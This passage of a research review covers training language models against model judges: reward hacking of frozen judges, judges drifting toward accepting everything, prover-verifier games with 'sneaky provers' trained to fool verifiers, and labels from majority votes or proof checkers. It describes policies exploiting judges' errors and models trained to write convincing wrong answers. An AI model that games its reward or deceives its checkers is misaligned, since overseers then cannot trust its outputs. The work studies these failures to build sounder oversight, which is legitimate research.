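| Qwen3-4B (same model as the policy) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Panel of three families, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

The explanation in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* is that a judge that reads a proposed answer mostly scores how plausible it looks, and that different models find the same things plausible. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the chance that judge i accepts it, which rises with s. If the judges' errors are independent for any given s, the chance that they all accept is the product of the qᵢ(s), averaged over wrong answers. This is at least the product of the judges' separate averages, which is what fully independent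 judges would give. Once training raises s enough that every judge is nearly sure to accept, a panel that must be unanimous to accept is nearly sure to accept too.

The data fit this account. All three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if the judges were fully independent. Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%.

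Instructing the judge to recompute the solution before scoring did not help much either, since it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept the candidate only if the two matched, even though it could see the candidate throughout. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate. It then accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones, a reward gap of 0.96 both before and after the policy's training.

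A judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake. It therefore cannot accept wrong candidates more often than it makes mistakes itself, which here is about 7% of the time. The recomputing judge accepted 72% of wrong candidates, about ten times that limit, so the candidate must have influenced the solution that the judge was supposed to reach independently.

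Three further training runs used the blind solver's verdict as the reward. The solver accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, which prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat over two rounds.

Committing to an answer first also requires a judge that can do the task. In a test on programming problems, a judge chose among 16 attempts, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* measured how far its acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. Committing first cut this excess from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the excess grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

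This is a serious limit when the judge is the weaker model. A judge that solves 66% of problems, like the one in the Google DeepMind experiment, would accept about 66% of right answers and at most 34% of wrong ones. Its reward gap would be at least 0.32 however reliable the policy became, provided the judge was equally accurate on the problems the policy got right and wrong. But the policy's remaining mistakes will tend to be on hard problems, where the judge also fails, and the gap then depends on the two models making different mistakes. The judge would also reject right answers to problems it cannot solve, so the policy would get no reward for solving them. The method also needs answers that a program can match, and two good fixes for a payment system may have almost no code in common.

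In self-play with Gemma-3-12B in both roles, three of five runs showed the same inflation and two showed none. The risk of exploitation is greatest when the policy is often wrong. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and after training its acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by only nine points. The judge's incentive to defer, by contrast, grows as the policy becomes more reliable. A developer who freezes the judge early in training and updates it late may therefore face both problems.

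### Errors that training tolerates

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give reason to doubt that frozen judges need much attention. They trained policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial rubrics, using 12 different judges, and had three frontier models score the results. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge tested, at an estimated grading cost of about 1% of that of the frontier models. Judges that agreed more closely with the frontier models did not reliably train better policies. On one medical test, GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46.

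These agreement figures come from fixed sets of responses, so they count a judge's errors without showing which ones a policy can exploit. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models about equally well, with F1 scores of roughly 0.76 out of 1. But training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, while a policy built from Qwen3 8B and judged by the same model ended up worse than before training.

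The Gemma judge was also three times the size of the largest policy, so its success is weak evidence about judges weaker than the policy. Frontier models did the final scoring, so answers that look right to every judge would have counted as improvements. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such shared biases.

When experiments flip rewards at random, the policy cannot trigger the errors. Gupta and Joshi report that one seven-billion-parameter model rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark even with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions. It reached 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size, however, collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped.

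Arunkumar and colleagues compared kinds of error within a single task, using an exact algorithm to score every explanation of an access-control decision. One faulty reward function checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant extra features. The policy learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three mattered. The faulty score reached 0.94 while the exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Random misreading of the citations only weakened learning. A reward function that confused related features did no clear harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly, and the same was true when a language model read the citations.

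Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each reward function preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure would follow. The trained policies had only about four billion parameters and the task was narrow, but the finding explains how both sides can be right about frozen judges. The risk of training against a judge depends on whether the policy can exploit its errors, so a judge with many errors can be safe, and one with few can be unsafe if it overrates something the policy can easily do more of.

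### Retraining on newer outputs

A frozen judge can fall behind even if the policy never exploits it, because better models make mistakes that are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without reference answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite these figures. A reward gap cannot exceed the share of wrong outputs the judge rejects, so on Qwen3-32B's solutions it was at most 0.17.

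Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and stay consistent with it to the end. Neither generator was being trained against the judge, so the figures compare two generators rather than one policy over time. The judge and the stronger generator also come from the same model family, which may have widened the difference, although nearly every judge showed the same pattern.

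Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether retraining helps. They sorted models into an older group, which solved about 25% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and a newer group, which solved about 45%. They then trained judges to pick the right solution from a pair by the same model, using three base models and three training methods. All nine judges trained on the older group's solutions scored lower on the newer group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. On the newer group's solutions, judges trained on that group scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than judges trained on the older group.

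Eight of the nine judges trained on the newer solutions did worse on the older ones, so the newer solutions were not simply harder to judge. Training an old judge further on new solutions recovered much of the loss, and for two of the three base models it brought the judge within a point of a newly trained one. Unfamiliar problems often caused larger drops, up to 10.2 points. A company would therefore need to refresh the tasks its reviewer sees as well as the changes.

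Retraining can also close particular loopholes. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose developers retrained it on short strings known to fool it. In ten training runs, this cut the average number of wrongful acceptances from 655 to 42 and eliminated every collapse that those acceptances had caused. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time, so one repair is unlikely to be enough.

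Weekly repairs may also come too late. In Wang's runs, hacking typically reached 30% of its possible depth within 13 to 49 steps. In the experiment with planted trigger words, consulting a perfect checker every ten steps kept accuracy from stalling permanently, but preventing collapse required consulting it every two steps.

Updating the judge without outside information may only delay exploitation. Gupta and Joshi compare rewards based on a model's confidence in its own answers. A policy exploited a frozen version near step 100, while a version that changed along with the policy held up for all 150 steps of the test. Rewards of the same type collapsed in longer runs in other work.

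So the company has to update its reviewer to keep training a policy that has begun to find the reviewer's errors. The policy's latest changes are the obvious training data, but if 90% of them are right, training the reviewer for accuracy on them rewards it for accepting everything. Singh and colleagues avoided this by pairing one right and one wrong solution from the same model, so the judge could not pick the right one just by trusting that model. They could build these pairs because they had the answer to every problem. To do the same, the company would first have to find out which of its policy's changes are wrong.

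## The case for changing the order of training: the verifier commits first

The company seems to face two bad options. If it freezes its reviewer, the large model exploits the reviewer's errors. If it retrains the reviewer for accuracy on recent changes, the reviewer learns to defer. Researchers who study *prover-verifier games* argue that training the two together can avoid both problems if the reviewer commits to a way of checking before the large model responds to it. Some of them also train a version of the large model to write convincing wrong answers, so that the reviewer always has errors to learn from.

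### A game between a prover and a verifier

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game. A *prover* (the policy) sends a message about a yes-or-no question, and a weaker *verifier* (the judge) reads the message and answers. The verifier is trained to answer correctly, while the prover is trained to get a yes from the verifier, whether or not yes is correct. Their goals therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no. For the company, the question is whether a code change is correct, and the large model is always trained to get a yes.

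The verifier assigns probability v to yes. Its loss is −log v when the right answer is yes and −log(1 − v) when the right answer is no. The prover's loss is −log v in both cases.

Anil and colleagues take their standard for a good verifier from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science about how a limited checker can test the claims of a more powerful party it does not trust. A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it when the correct answer is yes. It is *sound* if no prover can make it answer yes when the correct answer is no. With a prover that supplies the right proofs, a complete and sound verifier has a reward gap of 1. Soundness is much more demanding than a good score on a test set because it covers every message any prover could send.

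In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower plays its best reply. The leader chooses its strategy knowing what that reply will be.

### Why it matters who moves first

Suppose 90% of the large model's changes are correct. For every correct change, the model can write a test that demonstrates the fix, but no such test exists for a wrong change. The model can attach these tests or give only a fluent explanation. The reviewer can require a working test or accept every change. Each cell below gives the reviewer's accuracy, followed by the share of changes it accepts, which is the model's reward.

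| | Model attaches tests | Model writes only prose |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer insists on a test | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.00 |
| Reviewer accepts everything | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00 |

This game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the model attaches tests and the reviewer requires them. In the other, the model writes prose and the reviewer accepts everything. A reviewer that began requiring tests at the second equilibrium would reject every change and be right only 10% of the time. The model gains nothing by adding tests to changes the reviewer already accepts. If each player adapts only to what the other is doing now, training can stop at either equilibrium.

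Fixing who commits first removes this ambiguity. If the model commits first, it chooses prose, because the reviewer's best reply is then to accept everything, which gives the model a reward of 1.00 instead of 0.90. If the reviewer commits first, it requires tests, because the model's best reply is then to attach them.

Once a reviewer has started to accept everything, it is also hard to train it to stop. If 90% of the model's changes are right and the model attaches tests to a share t of those, a reviewer that insists on tests has an accuracy of 0.9t + 0.1. This is better than the 0.9 it gets by accepting everything only when t is above 89%. Once 97% of the model's changes are right, t has to be above about 97%.

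Anil and colleagues compare eight orders of play, which differ in which player chooses its weights first and when the players see the question. In four of them, the verifier sees the question before choosing and can memorise the answer. If the prover chooses first and the question comes last, the prover does best to send uninformative messages. If both choose at the same time, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which the verifier ignores the prover. Only the two orders in which the verifier chooses before the prover does and before the question appears guarantee that an equilibrium is complete and sound.

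Suppose the verifier commits to a strategy that leaves some errors. If a complete and sound strategy is available, the verifier could commit to that instead. The prover would then respond with valid proofs, and the verifier's loss would fall to zero. A strategy that leaves errors is therefore not optimal for a verifier that commits first, as long as a complete and sound one is available.

Not every protocol needs the checking side to commit first. The guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) depends on the prover committing first and its opponent replying.

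In machine learning, committing means freezing weights. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the leader as the outer loop of a nested training run, whose parameters change slowly while the follower trains in the inner loop. The company would freeze its reviewer, train the large model against it until the model's score stopped rising, and only then update the reviewer. In each round, the large model would exploit the reviewer's errors, as can happen with any frozen reviewer, but the errors exposed this way would become training data for the next reviewer.

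Anil and colleagues tested verifiers trained in this game on small images, each containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could see only part of an image, and the prover, which always argued for the same colour, told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. In the best of four runs, the verifier accepted every right claim and no wrong ones. When they optimised the messages directly, 99% of the claims it accepted were right. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated had seen only honest messages, so it learned to accept them all. It accepted every wrong claim, which put its reward gap at zero.

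### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applied the game to OpenAI language models solving grade-school math problems. The prover writes a full solution, and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. A single model plays two prover roles, and the prompt determines which one it plays. The *helpful prover* earns reward for solutions that are right and convincing, and the *sneaky prover* for solutions that are wrong and convincing.

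Write h(x) and s(x) for the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem x. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for a solution z, between 0 and 1, and let c(x, z) be 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier minimises

L = ½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

where ℓ is zero only when the score equals the truth. The prover maximises

R = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

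The second argument of r is 1 when the solution fits the assigned role. The theorem places two conditions on r. A solution that fits the role must receive a higher reward than one that does not, whatever scores the verifier gives them. Among solutions that fit the role, those with higher verifier scores must receive higher rewards.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, when the verifier leads, the equilibria of this game correspond to complete and sound protocols. If a protocol is complete and sound, the verifier's loss is zero, the helpful prover already has the highest possible reward, and the sneaky prover can do no better than a wrong solution that the verifier rejects. No player can therefore gain by changing strategy, so the protocol is an equilibrium. Conversely, the verifier must have zero loss at equilibrium, because a perfect verifier is among its options. If it gave any wrong solution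 a score above zero, the sneaky prover would earn more by writing that solution, and the verifier's loss would no longer be zero. The verifier must therefore give every wrong solution a score of zero.

The training approximates this order in rounds. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues first collect solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. They train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem, then freeze it and use reinforcement learning to train the prover in both roles on a separate set of problems. Both models restart from their original weights in every round, so only the collected solutions carry over.

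Training the reviewer on equal numbers of right and wrong changes does at least as much to prevent deference as having it commit first. Committing first makes the large model respond to the reviewer's checks, but the reviewer will learn to check only if checking improves its accuracy. Suppose tests exist for only a share d of the large model's right changes. If the reviewer learns from the model's ordinary output, 90% of which is right, it still does best to accept everything unless d is above 89%, even if it commits first. If half of its training examples are wrong, accepting everything gives 50% accuracy and requiring tests gives 0.5 + 0.5d, which is higher for any d above zero.

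Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and their main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to write wrong solutions as convincing as the right ones, and the helpful prover became more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with fresh provers that played only the sneaky role. After the first round, none of these learned within 8,000 training steps to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. The main verifier, which was smaller, remained exploitable until the fifth round.

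The benefits extended to people. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but this finding comes from a ten-person pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

Some of the improvement occurred without a sneaky prover. In another version, a prover without roles was rewarded only by the verifier's score, and each new verifier trained on a balanced, labelled sample of the exploits. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, as supporters of updating the judge would expect. People did not become noticeably better at judging these solutions, but that result comes from the same pilot. There is therefore limited evidence that the sneaky role adds anything beyond regular retraining.

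The theory was also an imperfect guide to choosing the reward. A reward that satisfied both of the theorem's conditions worked worse than the best reward, which broke the first condition. This was apparently because the helpful and sneaky provers adopted different styles under the reward that satisfied both. Even a very small classifier could tell them apart, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. The best reward gave −1 to every solution that scored below average for its problem and role, even if the solution fitted the role. Under this reward, the two roles became harder to tell apart in later rounds.

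### The accuracy cost of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover solely to reach correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and contractors judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the starting model's, but fewer of them were right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, against 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*, and suggest that it arises partly because the prover has to use the same text both to find the answer and to prove it.

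In February 2026, Kim and Lee tried separating these tasks. They first trained a *solver* for correctness alone, using an answer key. A *translator* then rewrote the solver's work as a proof that a smaller verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer when playing a faithful role, but in a sneaky role it was shown the correct answer and had to argue for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, equilibria correspond to a faithful translator and a complete and sound verifier.

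Kim and Lee's solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, solved 57.0% of test problems, and its translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A prover trained by a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues reached only 22.3%. That prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may explain much of its lower accuracy. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee show that translation can preserve accuracy, but they did not test whether it made the solutions easier for people to judge.

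With this separation, the solver never trains on the verifier's verdicts, so the verifier helps people check the solver's work but does not improve it.

### Worst cases and several provers

Anil and colleagues' theorem covers only verifiers that can rule out every wrongful acceptance. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, argue that the link between equilibria and good protocols no longer holds when a verifier is allowed some errors. A verifier that minimises its average loss can neglect rare inputs to do better on common ones.

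Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use the worst case. Let ε₁ be the verifier's highest chance of rejecting any correct output, and ε₂ its highest chance of accepting any incorrect one. A protocol is valid if ε₁ + ε₂ is below 1 whatever a dishonest prover does. The reward gap is at least 1 − ε₁ − ε₂, so a valid protocol keeps it positive for any mix of outputs. In their game, the verifier minimises ε₁ + ε₂ and the prover minimises ε₁ − ε₂. They prove that the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first.

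The result extends to two provers that share the goal of getting the verifier to accept. They may agree on a strategy in advance but cannot communicate while the verifier questions them. The company's reviewer could ask one copy of the large model what a function returns for a certain input, then ask another copy the same question in a separate session. To defend a faulty change, the copies would need to have prepared matching false answers to every question the reviewer might ask.

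In theory, this adds a great deal of power. With a single message from one prover, a verifier with limited computing time can check problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With a longer conversation, it can check problems in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. With two isolated provers, it can check problems in NEXP, including some whose written proofs would be exponentially long.

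The practical gains were smaller. Hammond and Adam-Day had GPT-4o-mini decide whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained a planted bug. After eight rounds of fine-tuning, verifiers that could question one or two provers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The verifier with two provers had the fewest programs that it got wrong in all ten attempts. But in a test of whether two graphs had the same structure, a verifier with one prover became almost perfect, and adding a second prover did not help. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the right strategy is harder to learn with more provers.

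### When the verifier is too weak

These theorems show how to reach a good verifier if one is available. Kim and Lee's proof explicitly assumes that some verifier can classify every solution perfectly. Few weak judges could do that on work they need help to assess.

Average accuracy gives little protection against a prover that can make many attempts. Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of ordinary wrong changes, and its errors on different attempts are independent. A sneaky prover that can try ten wrong changes per task will get one accepted on 97% of tasks. A helpful prover with ten tries will also get a right change accepted on nearly every task, so the reviewer can barely tell the two apart. Committing to such a reviewer does not help, because a policy can exploit it, as one did the fixed but faulty reward function of Arunkumar and colleagues.

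In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute showed similar training dynamics. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced rambling solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen settings caused the problems at either extreme. They also tested only school mathematics, so a company cannot assume that the same range applies to payment systems.

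### When nobody has the labels

Kirchner and colleagues used the answer key to label solutions as right or wrong for the verifier, to balance the training data, and to check whether each of the prover's solutions fitted its role. The helpful prover therefore did not learn from the verifier's scores alone.

Without an answer key, joint training can lead the verifier to reject too much rather than defer too much. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains a generator and a verifier together without labels. In one of its baselines, the verifier came to reject nearly everything, and the accuracy of the final answers fell from about 45% to almost zero. Requiring equal numbers of examples marked right and wrong, along with a different training algorithm, prevented the collapse, though equal numbers do not ensure that the marks are correct.

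A sneaky prover makes wrong answers easier to obtain, but an answer it intends to be wrong can turn out to be correct. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each program with a planted bug and confirmed that it failed at least one test. They also warn that training strong models to mislead weaker ones could make the strong models better at manipulating people. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) adds noise to the evidence instead of training a separate adversary, but the noise is not targeted at a judge's particular weaknesses.

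### When nobody commits

A verifier leads only if the prover has time to find its best reply. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the prover has to learn much faster than the verifier, and that each verifier update should include a correction for how the prover will respond. That correction requires second derivatives, which take too much computation for large models, and Hammond and Adam-Day leave it out of their own experiments.

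Anil and colleagues also skipped this calculation. They alternated updates to look for a Nash equilibrium, then tested the frozen verifier against a stronger prover. In one experiment, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update, although a leading verifier needs the prover to update more often than it does. The verifier still learned a perfect protocol, but the prover in that task could not forge the message that proved the answer was yes. Ordinary updates also treat the other player as fixed, so the prover did not exploit being the slower player. Anil and colleagues proved that a prover whose updates anticipated the verifier's reply would converge to messages carrying no information.

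Fast joint updates can lead to other useless outcomes even when the labels are reliable. *V1* (2026) trains a model to solve programming problems and to verify solutions, using test results as the ground truth. It describes two failures that its reward has to prevent. The verifier can learn to give every solution a safe score of 0.5. If the verifier trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the generator can also drift towards empty programs, which the verifier is rewarded for rejecting.

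A judge that shares weights with the policy cannot commit. Dash and colleagues note that training on labelled examples did not fully prevent their verifier from becoming more lenient.

The company could come closer to the intended order by freezing its reviewer for several weeks at a time and training a second copy of the large model to plant faults. It would know which of the second copy's changes were meant to be faulty, but it would still have to find out which of the first copy's changes were right.

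## Where the judge's labels come from

Once the company's reviewer accepts every change, the outcome depends on the records it trains on. The large model is still right 90% of the time, and the reviewer's own check is still 70% accurate. A reward gap of zero does not by itself make the large model worse. In the experiment of Arunkumar and colleagues, the policy's explanations stayed about as good after the reward became constant. The example must therefore also assume that worse work takes less effort to produce and that something in training favours low-effort work.

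A small penalty for each token would be enough to make the large model less accurate. While the reviewer rejects some changes, the penalty barely affects the scores. When all eight attempts pass, their scores differ only because of the penalty, and GRPO magnifies the difference. The large model then learns to write shorter changes and skip unusual cases.

### Whether checking pays again

The table shows the accuracy that the company's records would give the reviewer if it accepted everything and if it followed its check.

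| Records | Accept everything, policy 90% right | Follow check, policy 90% right | Accept everything, policy 60% right | Follow check, policy 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh independent labels | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Labels that repeat the policy's claims | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Independent labels, half right and half wrong | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With fresh independent labels, once the large model falls below 70%, the reviewer gets less reward for accepting everything than for using its check. Training then moves the reviewer back to its check, and the gap returns to 0.40. The large model improves until it passes 70%, when accepting everything again gets more reward. The reviewer can therefore keep the large model from becoming worse than the check, but it cannot preserve the large model's earlier 20-point lead over the check.

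In practice the floor is lower and less firm. When the large model is right 65% of the time, following the check beats accepting everything by only five points. The company would need about 700 labels for that difference to reach twice its standard error. At 60%, about 180 labels would be enough. If the effort of checking counts as a loss of 0.05 per verdict for the reviewer, the floor drops to 65%. The floor also varies between tasks, so quality can fall furthest where the reviewer's check is weakest.

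The floor also assumes that the reviewer can still check after a period in which checking brought no reward. *CoVerRL*, which trains one model to solve problems and verify its own solutions, shows how training can remove the reasoning behind a verdict. With extended reasoning turned off, the average response length fell from more than 500 tokens to almost zero within 100 steps. The model ended up stating only whether an answer was correct, and its verdicts were less accurate than those of a version that reasoned first.

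Labels that repeat the policy's claims set no lower limit on how well the policy performs. If the company records a change as good because the reviewer accepted it, a reviewer that accepts everything will score 100% against those records, even if only 50% or 10% of the policy's changes are actually good.

Most real labels would fall somewhere in between. Suppose an engineer reads the explanation before labelling each change, and the explanation persuades the engineer to pass a share d of the wrong changes. Suppose also that this happens equally often whether or not the reviewer's check flags the change. The reviewer does better to reject flagged changes only if

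(1 − 2d)(1 − p)q > p(1 − q)

When d is zero, this is the earlier condition that p must be below q. If the explanations succeed on 10% of wrong changes, the floor falls from 70% to 65%. At 25% it falls to 54%. At 50% it disappears, so the reviewer has no incentive to check even though the engineer doesn't believe every explanation.

In mathematics, a developer can measure how much the proposed answer influences a labeller's supposedly independent solution. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* does this for the judge that was told to solve each problem itself and then compare answers, but accepted far more wrong answers than its own error rate could explain. If the judge followed these instructions, at least 1.2 bits of information about the proposed answer had leaked into its solution.

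### Balanced training data

With equal numbers of right and wrong examples, following the reviewer's check works better than accepting every change, however good the large model becomes. In use, the reviewer will reject many correct changes, but it keeps its gap of 0.40.

*Critique to Verify* (2025) gives some evidence that the mix of right and wrong training examples matters. Its verifier learned to exploit its reward when about 75% of the examples were wrong, while training on balanced data was relatively stable. On the unbalanced data, a verifier that rejected everything would have scored about 75%.

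Balancing the data takes more labelling as the policy improves. To find 500 wrong changes, the company would have to label about 5,000 changes when the large model is right 90% of the time, and about 16,700 when it is right 97% of the time. It could take wrong changes from last year's model instead, but the reviewer might then learn to recognise which model wrote a change. A reviewer that did this would be perfectly accurate in training but would accept everything the current model wrote. Kirchner and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their helpful and sneaky provers adopted different styles.

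A reviewer can also guess the label from the task alone. Suppose the large model gets 95% of easy tasks right and 5% of hard ones, and the company draws equally from both. Half of the examples are right, and a reviewer that accepts every easy task and rejects every hard one is 95% accurate. Its reward gap across all tasks is 0.90. But GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and this reviewer gives them all the same score, so the large model learns nothing. The company needs right and wrong changes for the same task, written in the same style.

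*V1* comes close to this design. A model with four billion parameters writes several programs for each problem, then reads them in pairs and scores each from 1 to 10. Hidden tests supply the label y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The score is rescaled to a value v between 0 and 1, and the model earns a reward of 1 − |v − y| for scoring each program, but only if v is within 0.2 of y.

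The limit discourages the verifier from giving every program a score of 0.5. Without the limit, if half of the programs are right, a verifier that cannot yet tell which ones are right earns 0.5 on average whatever scores it gives, so it loses no reward by always choosing 0.5. With the limit, a score of 0.5 earns zero. *V1* trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one right program, to stop the model from learning to write empty programs.

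This rule still allows pairs of two correct programs, which become more common as the model improves. If the model is right 90% of the time and the pairs are random, 91% of the programs given to its verifier are correct. A verifier that accepted everything would then earn an average of 0.91 per program, even though the labels come from real tests. Using only pairs with one correct and one incorrect program would lower this to 0.5. The model in *V1* was far from that accuracy, solving only 53.9% of one coding benchmark even when it chose among 16 attempts per problem.

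At that level of ability, joint training worked well. Across three benchmarks, the model was 6.5 to 7.3 percentage points better at choosing among its own programs than a jointly trained model that scored programs one at a time. Training the verifier on the model's current programs also worked better than training it on programs collected beforehand. Although the model wrote half as many programs in training as a model trained only to write programs, its first attempts were 2.7 to 8.7 points more accurate.

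These results support updating the judge on current outputs when reliable labels are available. But the programs' rewards came from the tests, not from the verifier's scores. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly takes its labels for both solving and verifying from reference answers. A lenient verifier therefore could not have given a wrong answer a high reward in either case.

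### Agreement as a substitute for labels

A developer without an answer key can have the policy solve a problem many times and treat the most common answer as right, so the labels come entirely from the policy. This can work surprisingly well at first, because a wrong label can still produce some correct rewards. Suppose three of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and the other five each give a different wrong answer. The label is wrong, but those five attempts still correctly receive no reward. Once all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, all eight rewards are wrong.

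*CoVerRL* calls this the consensus trap and measures it in TTRL, a method that rewards the majority answer. As training made the model more consistent, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the majority answer stayed right on only about 70% of problems.

How long such training helps depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting improved only models with extra training in mathematics. A general three-billion-parameter model at first improved on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single answer. Rewarding models for confidence in their answers led to collapse in every setting tested.

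*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a related method in which a model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Training with this reward makes likely answers more likely. This should help if a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, but it should entrench the mistake if the percentages are reversed. The method can bring out knowledge that a model already has, but it provides no signal that the model's most likely answer is wrong.

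Wrong labels do less damage when they cannot change with the policy. Rahman and colleagues replaced some reference answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, most models did nearly as well as with clean labels. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with 70% replaced, while Llama models got worse once 50% were replaced. The errors came from the model, but the remaining labels were correct and did not change when the model's answers changed, whereas under majority voting the labels can change with every update.

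*CoVerRL* trains the same model to verify its own solutions, in the hope that reading the reasoning will reveal errors that counting answers cannot. It labels solutions with the majority answer as right and those with the least common answer as wrong, and trains on equal numbers of each. If the verifier rejects most of the majority solutions it reads for a problem, *CoVerRL* drops that problem from that round of training.

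In one experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the verifier went from filtering out about 22% of wrong majority answers to nearly 50%, while discarding only about 5% of right ones throughout. The reward gap therefore rose from about 0.17 to 0.45, and the share of correct training labels rose from 75% to 88%. The model's final score on a mathematics benchmark was 71.9%, compared with 64.6% when the verifier was left out of training.

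The verifier also got better at judging solutions from outside the training process. One Llama model's score rose from 58.6 to 70.0 on a test of mathematical judgement with known answers. Policy-influenced labels can therefore teach a model to check solutions better. But they don't guarantee a minimum level of accuracy, because nothing outside the model corrects the labels if the majority and the verifier make the same mistake. Even at the end of training, the verifier accepted about half of the wrong majority answers.

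### A proof checker as the source of labels

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from outside the model. The model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, and the majority answer becomes a candidate. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The software then searches for a proof, and if it finds one, the attempts that gave that answer earn a reward.

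On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the proof-checking process accepted were right, compared with 75.9% of those that a model judge accepted. But the process accepted fewer of the right answers, 88.0% compared with the judge's 96.1%. If both assessed the same answers, these figures imply that the judge accepted wrong answers about 1.9 times as often as the process did. The process's errors came mainly from the steps around the proof check, such as translating the problem incorrectly.

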